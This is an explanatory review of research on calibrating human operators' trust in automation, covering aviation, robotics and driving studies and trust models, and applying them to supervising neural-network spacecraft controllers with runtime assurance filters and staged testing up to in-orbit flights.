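# Calibrating operators' trust in autonomous systems: evidence from aviation and robotics, and its use for learned spacecraft controllers

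## What calibrated trust is, and why learned controllers make it hard

Calibrated trust is trust in an autonomous system that matches what the system can do. The idea comes from decades of research on operators, the people who supervise autopilots, ships' navigation systems and automated plants and can intervene. An operator's job is to rely on the system where it performs well and to step in where it does not. This is hardest for an operator on the loop, who supervises a system that acts without waiting for approval. (An operator in the loop approves each action before it happens.) Learned controllers, usually neural networks whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, make the job harder because they can run smoothly for a long time while the properties that will matter when something goes wrong remain hidden.

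### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Later space and defence work repeatedly uses this definition. An operator would not need trust if they could check every command in advance, which would remove the uncertainty, or if they lost nothing by a failure, which would remove the vulnerability.

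Reliance is the operator's behaviour, which is either to let the system act or to take over. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an aid but has no time to switch it on. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) notes in its survey of the trust literature that an overloaded operator may rely on an aid that she doubts.

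The usual terms for the two kinds of misplaced reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a flooded road. Disuse is failing to rely on a system when one should, as when a cook takes the battery out of the smoke alarm after burning the toast. Lee and See give industrial examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

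Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the alarming condition is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of healthy checks, about ten alarms in eleven will be false. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm will usually be right, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

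Calibration, in Lee and See's account, is a line on a graph. Put the system's capability on one axis and the operator's trust on the other; calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a talk about displays for pilots who supervise an automated dogfight, uses a version by Okamura and Yamada that also counts what the person could do unaided. Let P_auto be the probability that the system succeeds at the task, P_trust the operator's estimate of that probability, and P_man the probability that the operator would succeed by hand. Then:

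- overtrust: P_trust > P_man, while P_man > P_auto
- undertrust: P_trust < P_man, while P_man < P_auto

The two accounts can give different results for the same operator. Suppose a controller succeeds 95% of the time, an operator thinks it succeeds 80% of the time, and manual control succeeds 60% of the time. On Lee and See's graph she falls below the diagonal, because she underestimates the controller. By the inequalities, her trust is acceptable, because she correctly leaves the controller on. The inequalities are the more useful test for someone who runs a supervision desk, since they identify the errors that change a decision. But if the manual success rate rose to 85%, for example on an easier task, her underestimate would lead her to take over from a controller that would have done better.

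An operator's trust can also match a system's average reliability but be wrong in every situation. Suppose nine passes in ten take place in good light, where a controller succeeds 98% of the time, and the tenth in bad light, where it succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is about 90%. An operator who feels 90% confident on every pass matches that average, but she will not take over in bad light, when the controller usually fails. Her trust lacks resolution, meaning that it does not change when the system's reliability changes from one situation to another. Lee and See add specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system over the long run.

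Calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research needs, cites studies in which well-calibrated trust failed to improve performance. This is partly because the person and the machine may fail on the same cases. Knowing when the machine will fail then doesn't help, because the person cannot do better. Anyone supervising a spacecraft from the ground should ask early on what P_man is.

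### An inspection satellite with a network at the controls

The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme (STARS), which ran for three years at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, provides an example. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical mission in which a small satellite manoeuvres around another spacecraft to inspect it. A point on the target counts as inspected when it is sunlit and in the inspector's line of sight. The team tested the controllers in simulation and on drones that flew as if they were satellites.

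In each cycle of the control loop, a neural network takes in the satellite's state and outputs a desired command, a thrust or a rotation. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm ran it through simulated missions and adjusted it to earn more of a numerical reward. Before a command reaches the thrusters, a separate component called a runtime assurance filter checks it against safety limits. The filter either passes the command or changes it, where possible by the smallest correction that keeps the satellite safe. The STARS filter can enforce 14 constraints at once, among them distance from the target, speed, battery charge, temperature and keeping sensitive instruments away from the Sun.

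The design shows an operator at a ground station the spacecraft's state, the commands that the network proposed and the commands that the satellite carried out. The operator chooses which pre-trained network controls the spacecraft, sets the filter's limits, and can override everything with scripted commands. The operator cannot approve each command, because the network and most versions of the filter ran fast enough for ten control cycles a second on the kind of processors that satellites carry.

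So P_man here is the chance that a scripted command sent from the ground does the job, rather than a measure of a pilot's skill. The operator also has to judge two components, the filter and the network. She may have good reason to trust the filter to keep the satellite from hitting its target and much less reason to trust the network to finish the inspection. Trust that differs by component in this way has what Lee and See call functional specificity.

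### What the operator does not see

Hobbs and colleagues name four barriers to the space community's trust in machine-learning tools: uncertainty, opacity, brittleness and inflexibility. All four can be fully present even when the inspection goes perfectly.

**Uncertainty** is the system's chance of being wrong in the case at hand, whether or not anything displays it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained network of this kind is usually static and deterministic, so identical observations produce identical commands. A thrust command also has the same format whether the network handled the situation thousands of times in training or is close to the limit of what it can do. Operators on the ground can easily mistake the network's consistency for certainty.

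A controller that grew out of the STARS research has since flown on a small satellite. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement, though it stayed clear of the Sun throughout. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues then ran the flight data through a watchdog, a monitor that predicts when the controller will perform poorly or is outside tested conditions. The watchdog's forecast of success began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the requirement. The forecast is based on activity inside the controller's neural network, which an operator who watches only commands and attitude never sees. The test shows that such a signal can exist, but one scenario is little evidence of how dependable it is.

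**Opacity** is the operator's inability to see why the system acts as it does. On the same flight, the satellite correctly turned away from its assigned direction because the Sun was drawing near. An operator who saw only the growing pointing error could not have distinguished this from a controller failure. Reading the network's weights would not have helped her, because none of them is a rule about the Sun. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe typical control networks as small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes, yet two fully connected layers of 256 nodes have more than 65,000 weights between them.

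Odd behaviour can have causes outside the network. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes the LeLaR experiment, in which a learned controller turned the small satellite InnoCube by driving its reaction wheels (spinning wheels that rotate the spacecraft when they change speed). The wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start. The team compared commands, wheel speeds and attitude to distinguish these delays from measurement glitches. An operator who saw only the attitude might well have blamed the network.

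**Brittleness** is a sharp loss of performance outside the conditions for which designers built or trained the system. Hobbs and colleagues write that the STARS networks may fail when the satellite's state or dynamics leave the training domain. For the inspector, this could happen if the target tumbles in a way the simulations did not include. A long run of successes is weak evidence against brittleness if every success came from familiar conditions. The flight just described is encouraging because its results agreed closely with ground tests, but the watchdog rated the scenario as similar to the simulated data, so the flight is also weak evidence against brittleness.

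The runtime assurance filter can further hide brittleness. When the STARS team trained networks with the filter on and did not penalise its interventions, the networks came to depend on it for the safe manoeuvre in risky states. The satellite's path then looks safe, and the problem shows in the gap between desired and actual commands. The 14 constraints also do not cover everything the operator cares about, since a satellite can stay within all of them without inspecting anything.

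**Inflexibility** is the operator's inability to change the system's goals, limits or actions during a mission. She notices it only when she wants something different from what the network would do, such as when fuel runs low or a customer asks for another look at one panel. The STARS team had hoped to let operators reweight goals such as fuel use while the satellite flew, but the method was not mature enough to build in. An operator can swap one pre-trained network for another and adjust the filter's limits, but once a network is flying, she has few ways to direct a specific action short of overriding it.

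### How the four differ, and how they combine

Uncertainty and brittleness describe how well the controller performs, while opacity and inflexibility limit what the operator can learn about it and correct. An opaque, inflexible controller can still be excellent, and an operator who leaves it alone will then do well. But opacity removes one way to check whether the controller is excellent, and inflexibility removes the remedies if it isn't.

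Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. A display that reads "70% likely to succeed" reports uncertainty but doesn't show whether the 30% chance of failure comes from the lighting, the fuel or a faulty sensor. Even with good explanations, an operator may only be able to let the system run or override it. Directability, the operator's ability to shape what the system does while it runs, can also create new problems. If she loosens a distance limit to get a closer look, the spacecraft may enter a region that the network's training didn't cover.

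Brittleness and uncertainty are an especially bad combination because a model that estimates the controller's chance of success also learns from data, and outside that data its estimate can be as wrong as the controller's command. A brittle system can therefore report high confidence in situations where it fails. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues designed their watchdog to account for this. It predicts performance and also scores how much the current situation differs from the data it learned from. Without that score, an operator can't tell when the prediction is unreliable.

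### Removing a barrier is not the same as making trust accurate

A barrier to trust is anything that keeps trust low, so removing one raises trust whether or not the controller performs any better. For example, a designer might add a polished animation of the satellite's planned path that leads operators to trust the controller more. If the network is unreliable around tumbling targets and the animation looks just as smooth there, the result is overtrust. Taylor argues from the display designer's perspective that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the user to trust the system less.

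Two of the four barriers are good reasons for caution. An operator is right to distrust a brittle controller outside its training conditions. She needs a better controller, or a way to tell when it is outside those conditions, so that she can distrust it at the right times.

Still, there is a case for lowering barriers. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which autonomous spacecraft have had too little testing to earn trust, and this lack of trust prevents further testing. Where learned controllers rarely fly, disuse may be the more common mistake. The 2025 STARS paper discusses mitigating barriers, and it also describes an interface meant to let operators trust the network when it performs well and recognise when it is outside its capabilities. The interface had not yet been tested for this when the paper was written.

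In the earlier paper on readiness levels, Hobbs, Lyons and their co-authors distinguish trust from the maturity of the technology more clearly. They treat the two as separate axes and call high trust in an unready system over-confidence. Their top levels of trust require that operators find the system acceptable and understandable even in conditions known to provoke errors, so an operator who has seen it only in favorable conditions does not qualify.

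### Teammate or tool

Much of the research on these questions is now called human-autonomy teaming. It studies how people and autonomous systems work towards a common goal, including how they divide tasks, communicate, maintain a compatible understanding of the situation and come to trust or distrust. The field grew out of older engineering research on automation, which asked which functions to give to the person and which to the machine, and the psychology of human teams. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) takes ideas such as shared intent and shared mental models from team psychology. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 studies in 2022 and found most of them lab-based and of limited use for real operations.

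Researchers disagree about whether to call people and autonomous systems a "team". Lyons and colleagues argue for the term by comparing two machines whose decisions a pilot's life depends on. The pilot sets an autopilot much as one presses a button in a lift, but would recoil if a drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. Only the drone, they argue, evokes people's habits of cooperating with one another, which can make joint work more fluent. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) concludes that organisations should bring in AI as they would a new employee, starting with less critical tasks. However, *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study in the journal Human Factors, notes that use of the term "teammate" has grown faster than the evidence for it.

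"Teaming" is a poor description of how an operator works with the inspection satellite. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues reserve the word for a partnership that shares tasks, roles and workload and coordinates its actions, and use "interaction" for an exchange of information. The STARS network turns observations into commands and has no model of the operator. Its designers call their interface a teaming interface, but the operator is supervising the satellite, because she aligns it with her goals by changing settings and the network doesn't learn what she wants. The label matters because it affects what operators expect. A human wingman in trouble reports it by radio, and an operator who expects the same of a "teammate" may assume that a learned controller is working well because it hasn't reported a problem. "Tool" is also misleading, because people expect a tool to keep working as it has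 before, and a brittle controller may not.

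## How operators' trust forms and changes with experience

Operators have some level of trust in a controller before they see it do anything, and they revise that trust as the controller succeeds and fails. A failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it, and people tend to watch a system less closely the longer it runs without failing. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which students supervised a simulated system for an hour or so, so the numbers may not apply closely to satellite operations.

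### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir sorted the causes of trust into three layers in a 2015 review of 127 experimental studies. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the workload, the risks and the operator's mood. Learned trust concerns a particular system and comes from what the operator has heard about it beforehand and from using it.

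People who are inclined to trust automation can be better at detecting its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment that used a questionnaire to score people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they offer this as something to investigate. Given this result, hiring sceptics may not produce more vigilant operators.

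The situation affects trust partly because people compare the machine with themselves. In one study that Lee and See review, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. In another, participants were more confident in their own ability than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. So an operator can misjudge P_man, her own chance of success, as easily as the controller's.

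Lee and See distinguish three kinds of belief that can inform an operator's learned trust. Beliefs about performance concern what the automation does, including its record. Beliefs about process concern how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Beliefs about purpose concern why the designers built it and whether they intended the present use. An operator of the inspection satellite might know that the last nine inspections went well (performance), that a filter checks every command against a distance limit (process), and that the designers trained the network for slowly rotating targets (purpose). If the tenth target tumbles fast, the nine successes will mislead her, but she can recognize from her knowledge of the network's purpose that it wasn't trained for such a target.

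An operator's trust in a system can rest on beliefs about its record, how it works, and what it was designed to do. Trust that rests on only one of these is easily lost when the system does something unexpected. This is a particular problem with an opaque neural network, because the operator can form few beliefs about how it works and has to rely on its record and intended purpose.

Operators can trust automation before they know how well it performs. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it, and only later developed a sense of how dependable and predictable it was. Lee and See conclude that trust grows from whatever information is available. A ground operator on her first day has been briefed on the controller but hasn't seen it perform, so her initial trust is based on what she knows of its purpose.

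What colleagues say can also affect an operator's trust. In an experiment on alarms, false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slowdown. Most mathematical models of trust cover one person and one machine, so they leave out this influence. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and several robots, draws on the reputation systems of online markets, where a buyer can learn about a seller without having dealt with them.

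### A loop that can lock in early impressions

Operators' trust in a controller affects how much they use it, and therefore how much they see of its performance. Those who trust it let it run, watch it succeed and trust it more, while those who distrust it take over and learn nothing further about it. Lee and See point out that this matters most for automation that carries out actions. A person can ignore a system that highlights possible targets and still notice whether it highlights the right ones, but nobody can see how well an automatic pump controller works while running the pump by hand.

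Because of this loop, a small difference in initial trust can grow until one operator always uses the automation and another never does. Lee and See think the loop may explain some of the large differences between individuals in trust experiments. It would also leave an operator who switches the inspection satellite to scripted commands after one bad pass with no new evidence about the network, unless the network kept running in shadow mode, where the ground records its commands without carrying them out.

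A system's early reliability strongly affects how much operators trust it later. In the studies that Lee and See review, people who met an unreliable system continued to trust and use it less after it improved, and trust held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. However, people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it at its first error, so promising perfection does not seem to protect trust the way a good early record does.

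In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) lowered the reliability of a robot's autonomy at different points in a run. Participants operated the robot through a demanding course and could switch between its autonomy modes. The drops in reliability changed how much participants trusted the robot, as well as when and how often they switched modes. In 2013 the group published a further experiment that tracked trust during the run as well as at the end. Early drops in reliability reduced trust, but the questionnaire after the run did not detect this. Trust also showed inertia, meaning that it lagged behind what the robot was doing.

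A regression in the 2012 experiment showed that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, possibly because people who share control with a machine cannot always tell whether they or the machine made a mistake.

### What a failure costs

According to Lee and See, operators tend to base their trust in an automated system on its worst behavior, much as people do with each other. But in the studies they review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one, because operators can learn to work around a constant error. For example, an operator can correct for a satellite that always points two degrees to the left, but not for one that is off by half a degree in a different direction each time.

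A fault in one part of a system does not necessarily reduce operators' trust in the other parts. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant failed, operators kept their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is encouraging for a spacecraft whose operator has to judge a network and a safety filter separately, although Lee and See add that whether operators separate their trust this way depends on what the display shows.

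Researchers' estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting. That range is too wide for designers to use any single number from this literature as a reliability target.

### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned several of these findings into a model with four parameters for each person. It treats trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1, and takes the mean as the prediction:

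trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to a, and each failure adds another fixed weight, w_f, to b. The starting values of a and b set the person's initial trust and how firmly she holds it. Someone who starts at a = 80 and b = 20 has the same initial trust as someone who starts at a = 8 and b = 2, but the first person's trust changes much more slowly.

Take an operator who starts at 8 and 2, and suppose that a success has weight 1 and a failure has weight 4. (The weights are invented.)

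| What happens | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Ten successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 36 more successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| A second failure | 54 | 10 | 0.84 |

One failure lowers trust by more than ten successes had raised it, and the operator must see 36 further successes before trust returns to 0.90. The second failure lowers trust less than the first because the operator has more evidence by then. Experiments have also found that people adjust their trust less as they gain experience of a system whose reliability stays constant.

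Part of this asymmetry would remain even if failures and successes had equal weight. If both have a weight of 1 and trust again starts from a = 18 and b = 2, a success raises trust by about 0.005 and a failure lowers it by about 0.043, nine times as much, because a failure is more surprising to someone who expects success. A large drop after a failure therefore doesn't by itself show that an operator is overreacting. Guo and Yang did find an additional bias, since the fitted weight was larger for failure than for success in most of their participants.

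The bias has a lasting effect. If the system succeeds with probability r, trust in the model eventually settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With the invented weights and a controller that is right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.69, and more experience will never raise it to 0.90. Self-reported trust is a mark on a scale rather than an estimate of a probability, so 0.69 does not prove that the operator undertrusts the controller, but it does suggest that experience alone may not calibrate her trust.

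Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials in about an hour. The drones flagged possible threats in images with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants reported their trust after every trial. To predict one person's trust, the researchers fitted the model to the other 38, then gave it that person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison slightly favours the new model, because the older ones ran without the behavioural data they can normally use.

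Most participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but a second group's trust swung up and down throughout, and a third group's stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported very low trust almost all the way through.

### What the model leaves out

Guo and Yang acknowledge that their work is limited by assuming that the robot's ability never changes, that each task either succeeds or fails, and that the person learns the result immediately. The last two assumptions may not hold for a spacecraft inspection, which can partly succeed, and operators on the ground may not know the result until the images arrive.

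The model also leaves out the order of events. Because it only adds, the operator's trust is 0.75 after a failure followed by ten successes, the same as after ten successes followed by a failure. It therefore doesn't account for the evidence that a bad start does lasting harm. The model also omits lighting and fuel, so the trust of an operator who followed it would have no resolution: it would be the same whatever the lighting or fuel level.

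The model's assumption that the controller's ability is constant causes the largest errors after a long run of successes. Suppose the same operator has seen 1,000 successes, and a software update then breaks the controller so that it fails ten times in a row. The model still puts her trust at 0.96. Real operators may well lose trust faster than that, and some appear to lose far more. The National Academies report that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust splits into two clusters rather than falling by a similar amount for everyone, and that individual differences such as a general tendency to trust do not explain the split well. The model could not reproduce this split using the same pair of weights for every operator.

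In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) model how an operator's trust changes with a system's performance. In the model's simplest form, the next level of trust is a multiple of the present level plus a multiple of the system's latest performance, with one set of multipliers for good performance and another for bad. If the multiplier for present trust is below one, old evidence fades and recent failures count for more. The researchers fitted the model to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors. They suggest fitting it to clusters of similar people, so that a display could estimate an operator's trust without constantly asking about it.

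Neither model settles what happens to trust when a system's reliability actually changes, because most studies of trust over time used systems of constant reliability, as Marusich, Files and colleagues observe in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*. They expect people's trust to lag well behind when a system's trustworthiness fluctuates quickly, as a learned controller's does when it moves between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

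### Watching less when nothing goes wrong

Complacency is the usual name for insufficient monitoring of automation that rarely fails. It occurs only when the system is reliable and the operator has other things to do. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. To check whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults had produced this result, researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and found the same thing.

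When an operator checks a system less often because she trusts it, she sees fewer of its small faults, so her trust can keep growing while the faults continue.

An operator who seldom checks a reliable controller may not be doing anything wrong. If the controller fails on one pass in 1,000, an operator who studies every pass makes 999 fruitless checks for each useful one, and she has other work. Lee and See mention Moray's argument that a person who looks only occasionally may be balancing the effort of looking against the chance of a failure about as well as possible. On that view, telling operators to be more vigilant is pointless unless someone also reduces their workload or makes failures easier to see. In one flight simulation, though, participants detected the automation's failures substantially better after they took the monitoring task back for ten minutes.

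Results from the road are more mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers looked away from the road markedly more when the automation was on, but describe the overall literature as inconsistent.

### The more the system does, the harder the takeover

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study the effects of the degree of automation, which is how much of a task machines take over. The degree rises as a system moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions, or when it needs less from the person at any of those stages. Because the experiments had measured too many different things to average directly, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation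 between rankings that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (the person's grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

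More automation was associated with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a failure. The effect on workload was borderline, and two experiments found that more automation made people feel considerably busier.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, with figures of +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 for takeover after a breakdown. The researchers recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious concern. This matters for the inspection satellite, because its network selects all the individual actions and leaves none to the operator.

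The −0.90 deserves less weight than it usually gets. The results for individual experiments show that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The coding was also coarse, because it counted only statistically significant differences and ignored their size. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

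Jamieson and Skraaning object to the whole approach because they think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments on simple systems can't show how complex ones will behave. They want researchers to study complex workplaces and derive principles from those. In 2020 they reported an experiment on nuclear process control in which the trade-off did not appear. Wickens, who helped develop the model, defends it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) and argues that refinements can resolve some of the doubts about its use in design. The direction of the effect remains plausible for anyone who has to take over a task without preparation, but the coefficients are not a sound basis for predicting how much worse a trained satellite operator would do.

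The meta-analysis also measured performance rather than trust. An operator may handle a takeover badly because she trusted the system too much and stopped watching it, but she may also be out of practice or have no time to react.

### Following a robot that had lost its way

Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in a real building. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, taking half of them on a detour through the wrong room. While the participant was in the meeting room, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot now stood outside, pointing to an exit the participant had not used. All 26 participants followed its direction, including those it had led astray minutes earlier, although they could have left the way they had come in.

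With the weights in the worked example, one failure at the start would have lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.57, so one might expect at least a few people to refuse. The same group had seen a result closer to this in a virtual maze, where poor guidance cut self-reported trust by about half and people who lost trust tended to stop using the robot. People evidently decided differently when there was smoke, an alarm and a robot that seemed competent.

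It is harder to say that the participants overtrusted the robot. They may have trusted the university experimenters, rather than the robot, to keep them out of danger. They may also have regarded finding a meeting room and marking an emergency exit as separate functions, so that an error in the first did not reduce their trust in the second, just as plant operators kept trusting controllers that had not failed. Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether the earlier error had reduced anyone's trust. About 13 people saw the error, and a group that small could all have followed the robot even if as many as one person in five would generally refuse.

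In a small follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the way they had entered. This is disturbing, although those participants were not necessarily obeying the robot. The study shows that a recent, visible error may not stop people from relying on a machine under time pressure. Supervisors therefore cannot assume that one bad pass will make an operator cautious on the next.

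### F-16 pilots and a system that takes the controls

Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied pilots' trust in a system that acts in life-threatening situations, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to install in F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

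A case study of test pilots found that they trusted the system because its algorithm avoided nuisance activations, its recovery manoeuvre was much like the one a pilot would choose, and their training let them verify its reliability. In an online survey of 142 operational pilots, personal, situational and learned factors were all associated with trust, consistent with Hoff and Bashir's layers. Interviews from the first year of a longitudinal study showed that pilots generally trusted the system while keeping what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. Their trust grew as the system performed reliably and saved lives, and when something went wrong they tended to blame the hardware.

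Pilots with few flying hours trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did but scored higher on potential for complacency, so asking only about trust would not have revealed the difference.

Unlike laboratory experiments, these studies involve professional operators who used the system for months at real risk of death. However, they have no control group and rely on pilots' own reports. They can show that trust was high and what pilots thought had produced it, but not whether the trust was calibrated, because nobody varied the system's reliability to see whether trust changed with it.

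High trust was also unusually safe with this system. It acts only in the last moments before a crash, when the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented and P_man is close to zero, so the earlier inequalities almost rule out overtrust. High trust could still be dangerous earlier in the flight, if a pilot takes more risks because she has a backup. In the inspection satellite, the closest counterpart is the runtime assurance filter, which also intervenes only near a limit. The pilots' experience gives some reason to expect that operators could come to trust such a filter. It is much weaker evidence that they could come to trust the neural network, which is in control the whole time.

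## Establish how reliable the controller is, condition by condition

Whether an operator trusts a controller too much or too little depends on what the controller can do. The people who design her displays and training therefore need to know how often the inspection satellite's network succeeds under each condition, and how often her scripted commands would succeed instead. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether she should trust the network more or less.

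### Why one success rate is a poor target

An average success rate depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the controller. The controller from the earlier example succeeds on 98% of passes in good light and 20% in bad light. It averages about 90% when one pass in ten is in bad light, and 59% when half are. The average from a test campaign therefore applies to a mission only if the mission has the same mix of conditions, which it often won't, because good testers look for difficult cases.

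Engineers who select a controller by its average performance can also miss failures in the most obvious situations. A plot of the controller's actions under different conditions could show an operator those failures. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a network trained to choose whether LIME, a small satellite, should drift, turn its solar panels to the Sun, or unload momentum from its reaction wheels to slow them. Each training episode simulated six months of operations, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average reward. They then held most inputs at ordinary values, varied the battery charge and wheel speed, and plotted the network's choice at each combination. The choices looked random, even at the extremes, where the right action was obvious. After the researchers made the simulated satellite harder to keep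 alive and trained again, a pattern appeared, but the network mostly chose to drift whatever the inputs were.

The ranking of two controllers can also depend on what counts as success, so the operator needs a separate figure for each requirement. *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) compared a learned controller with a classical one in a simulator. The learned controller captured the target in 78.7% of attempts and the classical one in all of them. But the classical controller breached operational limits on 33.1% of time steps, and the learned controller's overall violation rate was a third of the classical one's. The classical controller is the better choice if only capture matters, but it may not be if the operator is also worried about a collision during the approach.

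### Five stages from simulation to orbit

Spacecraft engineers have traditionally tested whether software runs correctly on the flight computer, often by feeding it recorded data. Recorded data doesn't change in response to commands, so if the controller turns the satellite too far, the sensor readings continue as though it hadn't. In a closed-loop test, each command changes the state of a simulated satellite, and the new state becomes the controller's next input, so small mistakes can build up. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues argue for closed-loop tests at every stage of their 2026 framework. Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour would be stronger evidence, but the available methods work only for small problems over short periods.

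| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The network | Bad strategies, and rare combinations of conditions, because runs are cheap | Everything missing from the textbook equations |
| Detailed simulation | The network | Actuators at their limits, and subsystems that disturb each other | Whatever nobody thought to model |
| Flight processor in the loop | The network and its computer | Timing and interface errors | Real sensors and actuators |
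| Flight hardware in the loop | Also the attitude control board and reaction wheels | How real components respond to commands | The satellite's actual motion in space |
| Orbit | Everything | Whether the earlier stages were right | Conditions that the flight never met |

The network in the 2026 campaign produced waypoints, which are orientations for the satellite's existing control system to turn towards, rather than driving the wheels itself. The team trained it in a simple simulation and tested it in the same simulation with adaptive stress testing, a method that searches for conditions in which a system fails. They then tested it on a detailed model of the flight vehicle in Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator. For the processor tests, the network ran on the spacecraft's computer while a separate machine simulated the satellite's motion. For the hardware tests, the team added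 a twin of the satellite's attitude control board. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests before the flight.

The processor tests showed that the network was sending waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, so the team reduced the rate. The tests also revealed an error in the waypoint calculation. Both faults seem to lie in how the engineers connected the network to the satellite, rather than in the strategy the network had learned, which would explain why the simpler simulations had not exposed them.

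The team skipped one stage in their framework, robotic emulation, in which drones, robot arms or air bearings copy the satellite's motion in a laboratory. They skipped it because the network did no sensing or perception. That was reasonable for this controller, but the same reason would not apply to an inspection satellite that finds its target by camera. The team also had not yet injected faults, such as a broken sensor, into the hardware tests, so those eight tests do not show how the controller behaves on a damaged satellite.

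### Two networks in orbit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the flight of the learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. Unlike the network in the American campaign, this controller commanded the reaction wheels directly, once a second. The researchers counted a manoeuvre as successful if the error on all three axes fell below 1 degree and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. They flew one series that repeated the same turn and another with varied turns, and ran each with both the learned controller and the satellite's default classical controller.

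| Series | Learned controller succeeded | Classical controller succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

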